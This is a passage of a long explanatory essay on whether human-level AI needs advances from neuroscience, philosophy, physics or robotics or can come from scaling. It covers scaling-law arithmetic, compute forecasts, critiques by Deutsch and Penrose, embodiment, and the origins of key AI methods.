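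The comparison with flight is weaker as a forecast. Lift is one measurable quantity, and anyone can see whether a machine has left the ground. Intelligence covers many abilities, and nobody knows whether a few principles explain them. If Bach is right that 12 to 200 regularities remain to be found, building a mind may be much harder than building an aircraft.

### The argument from evolution

Evolution produced human minds without understanding anything. The philosopher David Chalmers argues that if evolution could do this, people probably can too, and before long. Shulman and Bostrom distinguish two readings of the argument. In the first, evolution's success may show that the problem isn't extremely hard, in which case engineers will find their own solution. In the second, engineers could repeat evolution on a computer.

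Shulman and Bostrom estimate what the repetition would cost. They put the number of neurons alive at one time at about 10²⁵, roughly a tenth of them in insects, and allow a billion years of evolution. A very simple simulated neuron takes about 1,000 operations per second. To get through the billion years in one year, a computer would need

10²⁵ × 10⁹ × 10³ = 10³⁷ operations per second.

Shulman and Bostrom's estimates run from 10³¹ for cruder models of neurons to 10⁴⁴ for more detailed ones, although their own inputs seem to put the lower end nearer 10³⁴. The fastest supercomputer of the time managed 10¹⁶. If computing power grew tenfold every 6.7 years, getting from there to 10³⁷ would take about 140 years. Engineers could need much less computing power if they selected only for intelligence, since evolution also had to select for traits like resistance to parasites. But Shulman and Bostrom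 can't say whether the reduction would be 5, 10 or 25 factors of ten.

Simply repeating evolution is therefore hopeless for now, and the argument works only with a better search method. Neural network training is better because it uses the slope of the error to choose each change, whereas in evolution a change is tested only by whether the animal leaves more offspring. But training finds only the parameters, and people still have to design the network.

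The other reading has a different problem, which is that we can't infer from our own existence whether intelligence evolves easily or only by extreme luck. Even if it arose on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, anyone asking how easily it evolves would be living on a planet where it had.

Evidence from other animals partly avoids this problem. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that traits linked to intelligence also appear in octopuses, crows and their relatives, and elephants. People would exist to ask the question even if octopuses were unintelligent, so the octopus's abilities are evidence that evolution can reach them by more than one path. However, none of these animals does science, so their abilities give little evidence about the step from clever animal to scientist. The earlier steps are also disputed. *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence*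 (2021) cites Conway Morris for the view that human-like intelligence was probable, and Lane for the view that it depended on a merger between two simple cells.

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection problem doesn't severely weaken the argument, but they find that, on some ways of reasoning about observers, the evidence is consistent with intelligence being exceptionally hard to evolve. They also note that the step from "evolution could" to "engineers can" needs separate support. Evolution shows that a mind can exist without anyone first understanding how minds work, but not whether a search that people could feasibly run would find one.

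### Scaling laws

Scaling laws are more direct evidence because they show how much a given amount of extra computation helps. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learns to predict the next one. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a perfect predictor would have a loss of 0.

In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They fitted the results with the formula

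L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

- L is the loss.
- N is the number of parameters.
- D is the number of tokens in the training text.
- E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, because nobody can predict text perfectly.
- A and a describe how much loss comes from having too few parameters, and how fast it shrinks as N grows.
- B and b do the same for too little text.

They published the values E = 1.69, A = 406.4, a = 0.34, B = 410.7 and b = 0.28. Their own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens, for which the formula gives

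L = 1.69 + 0.0835 + 0.1632 ≈ 1.937.

Now raise both numbers tenfold. This divides the middle term by 10^0.34, or about 2.19, and the last term by 10^0.28, or about 1.91:

L = 1.69 + 0.0382 + 0.0856 ≈ 1.814.

Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so compute rises a hundredfold, from about 5.9 × 10²³ operations to 5.9 × 10²⁵. This halves the gap between the loss and its floor E. The typical probability that the model gives to the right token (the geometric mean) rises from 14.4% to 16.3%, and it cannot exceed 18.5%.

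Later researchers corrected the constants. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reconstructed the data from the original figures and found that the published formula fits them badly. Its own fit has E = 1.82, A = 482, a = 0.348, B = 2,085 and b = 0.366. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) reports that rounding in the published values biases predictions significantly. The new constants reduce the benefit in the example by more than a quarter:

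| | Published constants | Refitted constants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Floor, E | 1.690 | 1.817 |
| Loss at 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.937 | 1.974 |
| Loss after raising both tenfold | 1.814 | 1.886 |
| Improvement | 0.123 | 0.088 |

The refit also removes a contradiction. For a fixed amount of compute, the loss is lowest when a × A/Nᵃ equals b × B/Dᵇ. For Chinchilla, the published constants give 0.028 and 0.046 respectively, so by its makers' formula the model should have been smaller and trained on more text. With the refitted constants, both values are about 0.028, which agrees with the widely used rule of 20 tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found inconsistencies of up to 15.2% in the reported model sizes, but correcting them hardly changed that rule.

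These constants describe particular experiments and aren't universal. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) points out that for one fixed compute budget, Hoffmann and colleagues' results favour 40 billion parameters with one dataset and method and 73 billion with another. The example also extrapolates far beyond the data. According to *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026), the 245 recovered data points stop at about 16 billion parameters and 318 billion tokens, so the enlarged model is more than 40 times as big as any model in the data. In the experiments in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, models trained for extremely long periods kept improving but more slowly than the formula predicts, which gives some reason for caution about such extrapolation.

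### Lower loss and greater ability

A lower loss means that a model predicts text better on average. That average includes every comma and common phrase, while the answer to a hard calculation may be one token in thousands. A model can therefore reduce its loss quite a lot without getting better at calculation.

A steady fall in the loss can also look like a sudden improvement on a task. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and fails if any of them is wrong. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds in 12% of attempts. At 95% it succeeds in 36%, and at 99% in 82%. The scaling formula predicts neither the success rate per step nor how many steps a lawyer's or an engineer's work requires. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) discusses both abilities that emerge as models grow and inverse scaling, in which larger models do worse at a task.

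People who think scaling is enough mainly point out that the loss, a measure of a model's prediction error, has kept falling in a regular way as models are scaled up. They also have to claim that a model with a low enough loss will have the abilities of human-level AI. That claim has to be settled by testing for those abilities, because the formula relating loss to scale doesn't predict them.

### The sciences this view depends on

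Sutton's argument assumes that computation keeps getting cheaper, and that depends largely on people outside AI research. Chip designers arrange the circuits. Specialists in lithography print them on silicon with light, whose wavelength limits how fine the lines can be. Materials scientists look for layers that still insulate when they are a few atoms thick, and for ways to carry off heat. Power engineers have to supply the electricity. Learning also draws on optimisation, the study of how to find good parameter values, and statistics, the study of how much one can learn from a sample. Mistakes in these areas waste computation. As *Agentic Large Language Models* shows, GPT-3 and Gopher learned from only one or two tokens per parameter, far fewer than a later rule recommends, so their makers used much of their compute to make the models larger when training on more text would have been a better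 use of it.

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train the leading models had grown by a factor of four to five each year since 2010. At a factor of four, the hundredfold increase in the example takes a little over three years. If it came only from computers getting cheaper at Shulman and Bostrom's rate, it would take more than 13 years. Developers have made up most of the difference by buying more chips and running them for longer, but they can't keep doing so at this rate forever.

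In another 2024 analysis, Epoch AI judged that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 3,400 times the enlarged model's run, would probably be feasible by 2030. It found that electricity was the tightest limit, followed by chip production. A leading chip from 2023 does roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling. Training the enlarged model in 100 days would take about 17,000 such chips and 24 megawatts. The larger run would take about 58 million chips and 81 gigawatts over the same period, more electricity than Germany uses on average. A longer run would need fewer chips and less power, but much of the reduction would have to come from more efficient chips.

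Whether these are required fields depends on how much compute human-level AI needs. If existing chips and power stations can supply enough, further advances in chip-making would help but aren't required. If human-level AI needs a thousand times more, it has to wait for new results in materials or lithography, just as Allen and Greaves think it has to wait for brain science. That wait would be easier to forecast than a wait for brain science, because chips have improved fairly steadily for decades. AI may also shorten it by helping to design chips.

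### What AI researchers said in 2025

Many AI researchers doubt that scaling will be enough. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey in which 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The 475 respondents were mostly academics and had chosen to take part, so they may not represent the field. Few academics get to train the largest models, which could make them either less informed about scaling or less invested in it.

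The result supports the mind-and-brain view less than it seems to, because the question was about current approaches. Sutton himself could have answered "very unlikely". The 76% would include both people who expect a better learning algorithm next year and people who expect to wait 50 years for the necessary neuroscience.

Models have made large gains on benchmarks since then, which should make the sceptics less confident. But developers changed training methods as well as model size, so the gains don't show that scaling alone produced them.

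### A proof that learning is intractable

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, make a much stronger objection. They claim to prove that no practical method can learn human-like cognition from data. Their argument concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can collect perfect examples of situations and of what people do in them. She has to find a program, within some limit on its length, whose behaviour is at least slightly human-like. Formally, the program A must satisfy

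Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation, Bₛ is the set of things a person might do in it, and B is the set of all possible behaviours. If 5 behaviours out of 100 are human-like, a random choice succeeds 5% of the time, and the program has to beat that by a small margin ε(n), where n is the length of the situation's description. The margin may shrink as n increases, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. Dr Ingenia's method also doesn't have to work every time.

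Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem intractable, meaning that the time needed to solve it grows faster than any fixed power of n. For example, if each extra bit of description doubled the time, 100 extra bits would multiply it by about 10³⁰.

The proof uses a puzzle that mathematicians already know to be intractable. The solver gets a set of examples, each a string of bits with a yes-or-no label, and must say which of two cases holds. Either a short, efficient program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. If Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method, she could run it on these examples and test the resulting program on new ones. A program that clearly beat chance would show that the labels were predictable, and repeated failure would show that they weren't. She would then have a fast solution to a puzzle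 that has none, so her method can't exist. Van Rooij and colleagues infer that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which looks human-like only until someone tests it rigorously.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, shows the flaw in this proof. The examples in the puzzle can follow almost any pattern that a computer can generate efficiently, but Dr Ingenia only has to learn human behaviour, which has a great deal of structure (people playing chess make legal moves, for example). Her method could work well on people and fail on the puzzle, in which case it would solve nothing intractable. The proof establishes only that no fast method can learn every pattern, which computer scientists have known for decades.

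Guerzhoy also applies the proof to tasks that machines can already do. If the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, replace human behaviour, the same steps "prove" that no practical method can learn to label the photographs, although convolutional networks do. They also "prove" that no practical method can learn to tell whether a picture is brighter than medium grey, which is a trivial task.

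A repaired proof would need a mathematical description of human behaviour and would have to account for inductive bias, the assumptions that make a learning method good at some patterns and bad at others. Convolution, for example, assumes that an object looks the same wherever it appears in a picture. One possible repair relies on people's ability to follow procedures whose results are very hard to predict, such as encrypting a message. Guerzhoy replies that people usually need pen and paper for this, and that learning may be easier if the data include the written steps. He doesn't claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable.

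Language models show that human writing has structure that a practical method can learn. The Chinchilla experiments used a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, so a random guess at the next token would be right about 0.003% of the time, while the Chinchilla formula gives a typical probability of 14% for the correct token. This result can't refute a theorem about how the computation required grows as situations become more complex.

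Even a sound version of the proof would not be a reason to wait for neuroscience. Van Rooij and colleagues let Dr Ingenia use any method and conclude that engineers can't feasibly build a human-like mind. A brain-inspired system that learned from human behaviour would face the same obstacle as a language model.

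## The view that philosophy, physics or robotics is the missing field

Some critics of today's AI methods think the missing knowledge lies outside brain science and computing. David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and pioneer of quantum computing, says it lies in philosophy, while the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose says physics. Some roboticists, psychologists and philosophers think intelligence needs a body, which would make robotics the missing field.

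### Deutsch: a theory of how people create knowledge

Deutsch made his case in the essay "Creative Blocks" (abridged version, Oxford Martin School, 2012). He starts from the universality of computation, the principle that a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can simulate any physical object in as much detail as one likes. A brain is a physical object, so some program can do whatever a brain does.

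Deutsch thinks people differ from apes, and from all existing programs, because they can create new explanations. They do this as the philosopher Karl Popper described, by guessing and then looking for faults in their guesses. Nobody knows how to write a program that does the same. Deutsch thinks programmers can't say what it would have to do until they understand how knowledge grows, so he calls the problem one of philosophy rather than computer science or brain research. The missing theory might be short, since the information for an ability that humans have and chimpanzees lack must fit into the small differences between their DNA.

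Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, explains why he thinks common learning methods can't do the job. One of these is Bayesian updating, which revises the probability of a guess *h* in the light of evidence *e*:

P(*h* | *e*) = P(*e* | *h*) × P(*h*) / P(*e*)

Suppose someone watches a stranger cut a groove in a piece of wood. She thinks he is either decorating it (70%) or testing his knife (30%). Then he puts dry kindling in the groove, which she would expect 1% of the time from a decorator and 2% of the time from a knife-tester. Bayes' rule changes her probabilities to 54% and 46%. He is actually making a fire, but the rule only divides probability among the guesses on her list, and that wasn't one of them. She could start with a list of every possible computer program, as Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. But nobody can work through such a list, so she would still need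 a way to decide which guesses to try.

Deutsch's other objection applies to nearly all of machine learning. The training methods described so far need a fixed measure of success, such as a loss or a reward. He thinks there is no such measure for explanations, because people change their minds about what needs explaining as they go. He therefore expects that engineers will have to give up on training a program to meet a testable objective.

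Engineers often build things they can't specify, which is a problem for this view. Nobody can write down the rules for recognising a face, yet training produces networks that recognise faces. A commenter in *Creative blocks*, a discussion of the essay on the forum LessWrong, argues similarly that creativity must be some form of search, so AI needs better learning and search algorithms. Deutsch agrees that the quest for understanding is a search in the broadest sense, but answers that the searcher creates and revises the objectives along the way, whereas a face recogniser has a fixed objective.

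But evolution, with a fixed test and no theory of knowledge, produced people who choose their own objectives. Deutsch considers evolving an AI in a virtual world, but objects that this would probably cause vast suffering and might produce a culture that stamps out new ideas. Those are good reasons not to try it, but they don't show that it would fail. So philosophy is required only if every affordable kind of training fails too, and Deutsch gives much less argument for that.

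### What would count as creating an explanation

In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch says a good explanation is hard to vary. The tilt of the Earth's axis explains the seasons, and changing almost any detail spoils the explanation. A myth in which a goddess's grief brings winter is easy to vary, because another god's anger would explain winter equally well.

A language model can recite the explanation about the Earth's tilt because its training text contains it, so a test has to rule out copying. Albergotti (2026), in *Demis Hassabis on the link between AI for art and AI for science*, describes what Hassabis calls the Einstein test, which is whether a model could rediscover relativity from only the evidence that Einstein had. Albergotti's answer for today's models is "Probably not." The test addresses copying, but the examiner still chooses the problem, and Hassabis thinks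 that this choice matters too. According to Observer's *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026), he includes forming the right questions and hypotheses in the "true creativity" that he expects to mark the arrival of AGI. He expects AGI in five to eight years and, unlike Deutsch, doesn't treat an advance in philosophy as a prerequisite.

On 24 September 2025, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman asked Deutsch about a hypothetical future model, "GPT-8", that had solved quantum gravity (the problem of reconciling quantum theory with general relativity) and could explain why it chose the problem and how it found the answer. SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* describes the event. Deutsch accepted this as convincing evidence of general intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch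 argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*. By this standard, the new mathematics that AI systems have begun to write isn't enough if people chose the problems.

The model's account of its reasons would be the weakest part of the evidence, since a language model can write a plausible one whether or not it is true. Failing such a test wouldn't prove much either. Deutsch himself thinks that for hundreds of thousands of years early humans could create explanations but hardly invented anything, because they used the ability mainly to work out what their elders were doing.

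Deutsch doesn't see present systems as a step in this direction. In Sana's *David Deutsch*, a podcast interview, he calls language models very useful and guesses that he writes twice as fast with them, but says they are "almost the opposite" of AGI. One interviewer, Gustav Söderström of Spotify, objected that their output looks a lot like ours. Since engineers roughly copied the neuron, he said, the simplest explanation is that the models do what we do. Deutsch replied that much of what people do creates no knowledge. Adding 357 to 753 is mindless, he said, but a gardener keeps guessing what the garden should be while working on it.

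Deutsch said that a sign of AGI coming would be a published theory of what general intelligence is, rather than anything in a machine. This is hard to reconcile with his answer to Altman. If a descendant of today's models passed the quantum-gravity test and nobody had written the theory, he would have to accept that general intelligence had arrived without requiring philosophy.

### Penrose: physics that no computer can simulate

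Conscious Entities' *Why no AGI?* (2015), a commentary on Deutsch's essay, points out a simpler argument that thinking machines are possible: the brain thinks, so a machine should be able to. But this shows only that some physical device can think. Deutsch needs universality to conclude that a computer program can, and Penrose rejects that step.

Penrose's argument, from *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), rests on a theorem Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules precise enough for a computer to list everything they prove. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. For any such system F that includes basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to write a statement G about whole numbers that amounts to "F does not prove G".

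Suppose F did prove G. A computer could check the proof, and F can do the same check as arithmetic, so F would also prove that it proves G. That contradicts G, so F would be inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it doesn't prove G. That is what G states, so G is true.

Penrose applies this to mathematicians:

1. Suppose a program could reproduce everything that mathematicians are able to establish. Then some formal system F proves exactly the same statements.
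2. Mathematicians can see that their own methods lead only to truths, so they know that F is consistent.
3. They can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
4. F doesn't prove G, so mathematicians can establish something that F can't. This contradicts step 1.

Penrose concludes that no program can reproduce human mathematical understanding. Because computers can simulate the known laws of physics to any accuracy, he argues that the brain must rely on undiscovered laws. He expects to find them where quantum theory meets gravity. With the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff, he suggested that these laws act in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside neurons. A quantum computer wouldn't help, because it can compute only what an ordinary computer could compute with enough time. Deutsch says that he and most other researchers in quantum computation find such explanations implausible, though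 his essay doesn't explain why.

Most critics attack step 2. Gödel's reasoning establishes only that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and a computer can prove that as well. To conclude that G is true, mathematicians have to know that F is consistent. But F would be a complete description of their reasoning, perhaps billions of lines long, and nobody could tell whether it was consistent by looking at it. They can't just trust that their methods are consistent, either. Gottlob Frege spent years building a logical foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it. Gödel also proved that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. If mathematicians were such a system, they couldn't prove their own consistency, and so far nobody has proved it.

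Penrose replies that mistakes like Frege's don't matter, because mathematicians can recognise and correct them. He is concerned with what they would accept as beyond doubt after careful checking. In 1994 he also gave a version of his argument that doesn't require anyone to inspect F. A mathematician supposes that she is F. Her methods and this supposition together form a larger system, F′. She trusts her methods, so under the supposition she also trusts whatever F′ proves. She therefore takes F′ to be consistent and accepts its Gödel statement. But she has used only her methods and the supposition to reach that statement, so F′ must prove it too, which a consistent F′ can't do. She concludes that she isn't F.

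Chalmers replied in 1995 that any reasoner who is certain of her own soundness runs into a contradiction, whether or not she is a computer. Penrose didn't accept this, but most logicians who have examined Penrose's argument think it fails.

Even a valid version of Penrose's argument would matter little for human-level AI, because hardly any job involves recognising the Gödel statement of one's own reasoning. A Google DeepMind model won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, as Observer notes, and it ran on ordinary computers. This doesn't refute Penrose, because Olympiad proofs fit within known formal systems, but so does most of the mathematics that people are paid to do. To show that human-level AI depends on physics, he would also have to show that everyday understanding relies on the same uncomputable process. He believes it does, but Gödel's theorem doesn't support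 that claim.

### Embodiment: a body in a real environment

The embodiment argument is about how a mind gets its knowledge. The chapter on embodied AI in AAAI (2025), the report whose survey found that most respondents doubted scaling would be enough, is a recent statement of it. Alan Mackworth, who was early to propose robot football as a test for AI, chaired the chapter.

The argument for robotics is that an agent has to know what its actions cause in order to act well. Text leaves out much of the everyday knowledge that writers assume readers have, and someone who only reads or watches learns which things go together rather than what causes what. An agent that acts can test its beliefs about causes and correct them. On this view, intelligence develops through a body's interaction with a real environment, so building it requires robots.

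A barometer illustrates the difference between observing and intervening. Suppose the needle is low on 20% of days, and storms follow 80% of those days and 10% of the others, which is 24% of days overall. Someone who only watches can't tell whether the needle causes storms or merely responds to the weather, because both would produce the same records. They could find out by pushing the needle down on random days. Storms would follow 80% of those days if the needle causes them, and 24% if it doesn't.

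Supporters also hold that part of an agent's intelligence lies in its body. Around 1990 the engineer Tad McGeer built legs that walk down a gentle slope with no motor or computer. Their shape and weight control movements that a badly designed robot would need a program to control.

The argument is weakest where it moves from needing to act to needing a body. Mackworth's chapter concedes that embodiment is "not strictly necessary" for learning causal models. A program that changes one line of code and reruns the tests is experimenting, as the barometer experimenter does, but without hands. Text also contains reports of other people's experiments, including many on the weather. Supporters can reply that software and simulations are too tidy, and that an agent may learn to exploit a simulator's simplifications and then fail outside it. The chapter asks whether simulated agents are "doomed to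 succeed" in this way. Albergotti reports Hassabis's view that AI must understand "the world of atoms" and suggests that training on images, video and sound could supply some of the missing knowledge. Mackworth's chapter disagrees, at least about learning to act, because a model that only watches video gets no practice at acting.

AAAI also asked researchers about embodiment, but only 31% of the 475 respondents (about 147 people) chose to answer, and they were probably more interested in the subject than the rest.

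| What they were asked about | Answer |
| --- | --- |
| Embodiment is important for the future of AI research | 75% agreed |
| Ideas about embodiment from psychology, neuroscience and philosophy help in developing embodied AI | 80% agreed |
| Robotics, as opposed to simulated worlds, in embodied AI research | 52% useful, 20% essential |
| Artificial evolution is a promising route to embodied AI | 35% agreed |

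The 75% is about 110 people, less than a quarter of everyone who took the survey. They called embodiment important for research, a weaker claim than that AI can't reach human level without it. The 80% were answering a question about building embodied AI, so their answers don't show that they think AI in general needs those fields. Even in this group, only about 29 people thought that embodied AI requires robotics.

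Robotics is clearly a required field if human-level AI has to do physical work. How human-level AI is defined also affects forecasts of when it will arrive. IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017) asked when computers would be as capable as the brain. The roboticist Rodney Brooks changed the question to when "computers/robots" would be recognisably as intelligent and as conscious as humans, and answered well over 100 years. The psychologist Gary Marcus gave 20 to 50 years for machines that could read, understand and reason about new situations as fluently as people. Brooks had set a much harder target, though the two men may also differ in outlook.

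If human-level AI covers only cognitive work, it requires robotics only if thinking well depends on having had a body. The relevance of Zador and colleagues' embodied Turing test rests on the same assumption. Some desk jobs could test it. For example, a mechanic on a telephone helpline has to work out from a customer's description why a washing machine bangs during the spin cycle, and suggest something safe to try. A human mechanic knows this partly from years of handling machines. If an AI trained on manuals, repair videos and past calls does the job equally well, it didn't need a body for it. If such systems keep failing at this kind of work while robots with similar training succeed, the case for embodiment becomes much stronger.

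## Where past advances in AI came from

Both sides of this dispute appeal to history. Those who think AI needs neuroscience point out that neural networks began as models of brain cells, while "The Bitter Lesson" is based on Sutton's reading of four past successes. We can judge such appeals by asking whether each advance would have come without the outside field. We can also ask whether it used a finding that was new at the time, which AI may have had to wait for, or a general idea that was already decades old.

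If someone reached much the same method by another route, AI could probably have done without the field that inspired the better-known version.

### Artificial neurons

In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts published a mathematical model of a neuron. The model neuron adds up its inputs and fires if the total reaches a threshold. Given two inputs that are each 0 or 1, a neuron with a threshold of 2 fires only if both are 1 (logical AND), and a neuron with a threshold of 1 fires if either is 1 (OR). An input that blocks firing gives NOT, so networks of these neurons can compute any logical function of their inputs.

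The model relied on two already known facts about brains, that neurons are separate cells and that they fire either fully or not at all. The idea that networks of simple elements produce intelligence had become firmly established a few decades earlier, after a dispute between the anatomists Golgi and Cajal, according to Stanford HAI's *The intertwined quest for understanding biological intelligence and creating artificial intelligence* (2018).

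McCulloch and Pitts's units didn't learn, so someone had to choose every connection. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt added a learning rule in the late 1950s. Later researchers replaced the all-or-nothing threshold with a graded output, because training uses the slope of a unit's output to adjust its connections, and a threshold has no usable slope. Today's artificial neurons therefore lack one of the two features that McCulloch and Pitts took from physiology.

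Statistics offered another route to neural networks. Statisticians had fitted weighted sums to data since 1805, and in 1981 Jerome Friedman and Werner Stuetzle published a method for analysing data that passes several weighted sums through curves and adds the results. This is very nearly a neural network with one hidden layer, and they developed it without modelling brains. Their method came 38 years after McCulloch and Pitts's paper, so neuroscience may have saved AI decades.

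### Convolutional networks

Hubel and Wiesel published their main results on the cat's visual cortex in 1959 and 1962, and Fukushima's Neocognitron followed in 1980. Stanford HAI's list of ideas that AI took from the cortex includes simple and complex cells, processing in successive stages, the map-like layout of visual areas, and normalisation, in which the activity of neighbouring neurons scales a neuron's response.

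Fukushima's network lacked an effective way to train all its layers together. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained a similar design by backpropagation to read handwritten digits. AlexNet, in 2012, was much larger, ran on graphics chips and learned from more than a million labelled photographs.

Training methods also improved. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes how Andrej Karpathy rebuilt LeCun's 1989 network at its original size. With a modern loss function, a modern training algorithm and better protection against memorising the examples, it made 60% fewer errors, and none of these changes required another discovery about the cortex.

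Speech recognition researchers did roughly what the engineer imagined earlier does when reusing one small detector across a picture. In the late 1980s, Alex Waibel and colleagues built a network that applied the same weights at every moment of a recording, because a consonant can begin at any time. They were already working with neural networks, though, so their work wasn't fully independent of brain research.

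### Temporal difference learning

Of the six cases, temporal difference learning has the best claim to have used a recent finding, although the finding came from psychology. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed that animals learn from surprise. In their model, a bell's association with food changes in proportion to the difference between the food the animal gets and the food it expected. Sutton and Andrew Barto extended this idea in 1981 to predictions that change from moment to moment, and Sutton published the general method in 1988. Engineers then combined it with neural networks, which estimate the value of situations the system has never encountered.

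But Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had used a similar method in a draughts program by 1959, 13 years before Rescorla and Wagner's paper. The program adjusted its score for a position towards its score for a position some moves later. Sutton and Barto say in their textbook that Samuel didn't mention animal learning and apparently took his inspiration from Claude Shannon's proposal for a chess program.

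Neuroscience later benefited from the method. Wolfram Schultz had recorded dopamine neurons in monkeys that learned to expect juice after a signal. The learning rule given earlier changes its estimates in proportion to *r* + V(*s′*) − V(*s*), which is the error in the prediction. Let the juice be worth 1:

| Event | Calculation | Prediction error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Juice, before the monkey has learned | 1 + 0 − 0 | 1 |
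| Signal, after learning | 0 + 1 − 0 | 1 |
| Juice, after learning | 1 + 0 − 1 | 0 |
| No juice when the monkey expects it | 0 + 0 − 1 | −1 |

The neurons behaved in the same way. At first they fired in a burst when the juice came unexpectedly. Later they fired at the signal instead, and their firing dropped below its normal rate when the juice didn't come. In 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague explained this firing as prediction errors, using a theory that AI researchers had already worked out.

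### Backpropagation

Training requires the slope of the error with respect to every parameter, including those in early layers. Suppose a network multiplies its input by *w*₁ = 2 and the result by *w*₂ = 1. For the input 3 it outputs 6, but the right answer is 9. The slope of the squared error with respect to the output is 2 × (6 − 9) = −6. The slope for *w*₂ is this number times the second layer's input, or −6 × 6 = −36. To get the slope for *w*₁, the calculation goes back through the second layer by multiplying −6 by *w*₂, then multiplies by the original input, which gives −6 × 1 × 3 = −18. One backward pass like this gives all the slopes, even in a network with billions of parameters.

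Backpropagation is based on the chain rule of calculus, which dates from the seventeenth century. Henry Kelley used a form of the method in 1960 to calculate flight paths, and Seppo Linnainmaa published the general version in 1970 while studying rounding errors. Paul Werbos applied it to neural networks, and has said that he arrived at the idea by trying to put Freud's theory of psychic energy into mathematics. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that it lets the inner layers of a network learn useful features.

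Rumelhart was a psychologist and Hinton had studied psychology, so cognitive science supplied some of the people behind backpropagation and their reasons for caring about networks, but not the method itself. Brains may not use backpropagation. Stanford HAI explains that a synapse (a connection between neurons) can adjust itself only with information that physically reaches it, and that it is still unclear how the brain finds the synapses responsible for a mistake.

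### The transformer

The transformer is the network design behind today's language models. Most earlier language networks were recurrent, meaning they read text one word at a time and carried a summary forward. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio let a translation network use every word of the original sentence and calculate how much weight to give each one, a method called attention. Three years later Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google created the transformer by removing the recurrent part and relying on attention, so training could process all the words of a text at once.

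To interpret "it" in a sentence about a cup and a table, for example, the network might give "cup" a score of 2 and "table" a score of 0. It turns these scores into weights by raising *e* to each score and dividing each result by their sum, which gives 88% and 12%. It then mixes information from the two words in that proportion. Training determines how the network scores words.

In an email that Karpathy made public in 2024, Bahdanau traced the idea of attention to translation exercises at school, in which he moved back and forth between two sentences. He recalled that Bengio suggested the word "attention" late in the writing of the paper. If his account is right, the idea came from everyday experience of translating rather than from the study of human attention, which Stanford HAI credits. The Google team argued for dropping recurrence mainly because it would make training faster and links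 between distant words easier to learn.

### Diffusion models

Many programs that generate images are diffusion models. They learn by adding noise to pictures in small steps and training a network to undo it. If *x* is the brightness of a pixel and ε is random noise, one step might be

*x* ← √0.98 · *x* + √0.02 · ε

After 500 steps, less than 1% of the original value remains and the picture is almost pure noise. To make a new picture, the program starts from noise and uses the trained network to reverse the steps.

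The mathematics of diffusion models came from statistical physics, where it describes processes such as ink spreading through water. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues brought it into machine learning in 2015. They relied on a 1949 result showing that if the steps are small enough, each step that removes noise has the same simple mathematical form as a step that adds it, so the network has only a few quantities to estimate. A group at Berkeley simplified the training in 2020 and got high-quality images. Meanwhile, Yang Song and Stefano Ermon had developed a closely related method from a statistical technique, though they also used a procedure from physics to generate their images. The physics that helped here had been in textbooks for decades, whereas Penrose thinks a mind requires physical laws that haven't been discovered.

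### The case that neuroscience drove AI

Demis Hassabis, Dharshan Kumaran, Christopher Summerfield and Matthew Botvinick made the best-known case for neuroscience in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017). All four had backgrounds in neuroscience and worked at DeepMind. They argue that the brain can inspire new AI methods and validate existing ones, since finding a method in the brain is a reason to think it could be part of a general intelligence. Dopamine is an example of validation. Validation can be useful even when the method came first, because it helps a laboratory choose which of many ideas deserves years of work.

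Claimed examples of neuroscience inspiring AI vary in strength. One is experience replay, which the Atari-playing DQN used to store past moves and practise on them again, much as the hippocampus (a brain region involved in memory) replays recent events. But Long-Ji Lin had introduced experience replay in AI by 1992, two years before the best-known recordings of replay in sleeping rats.

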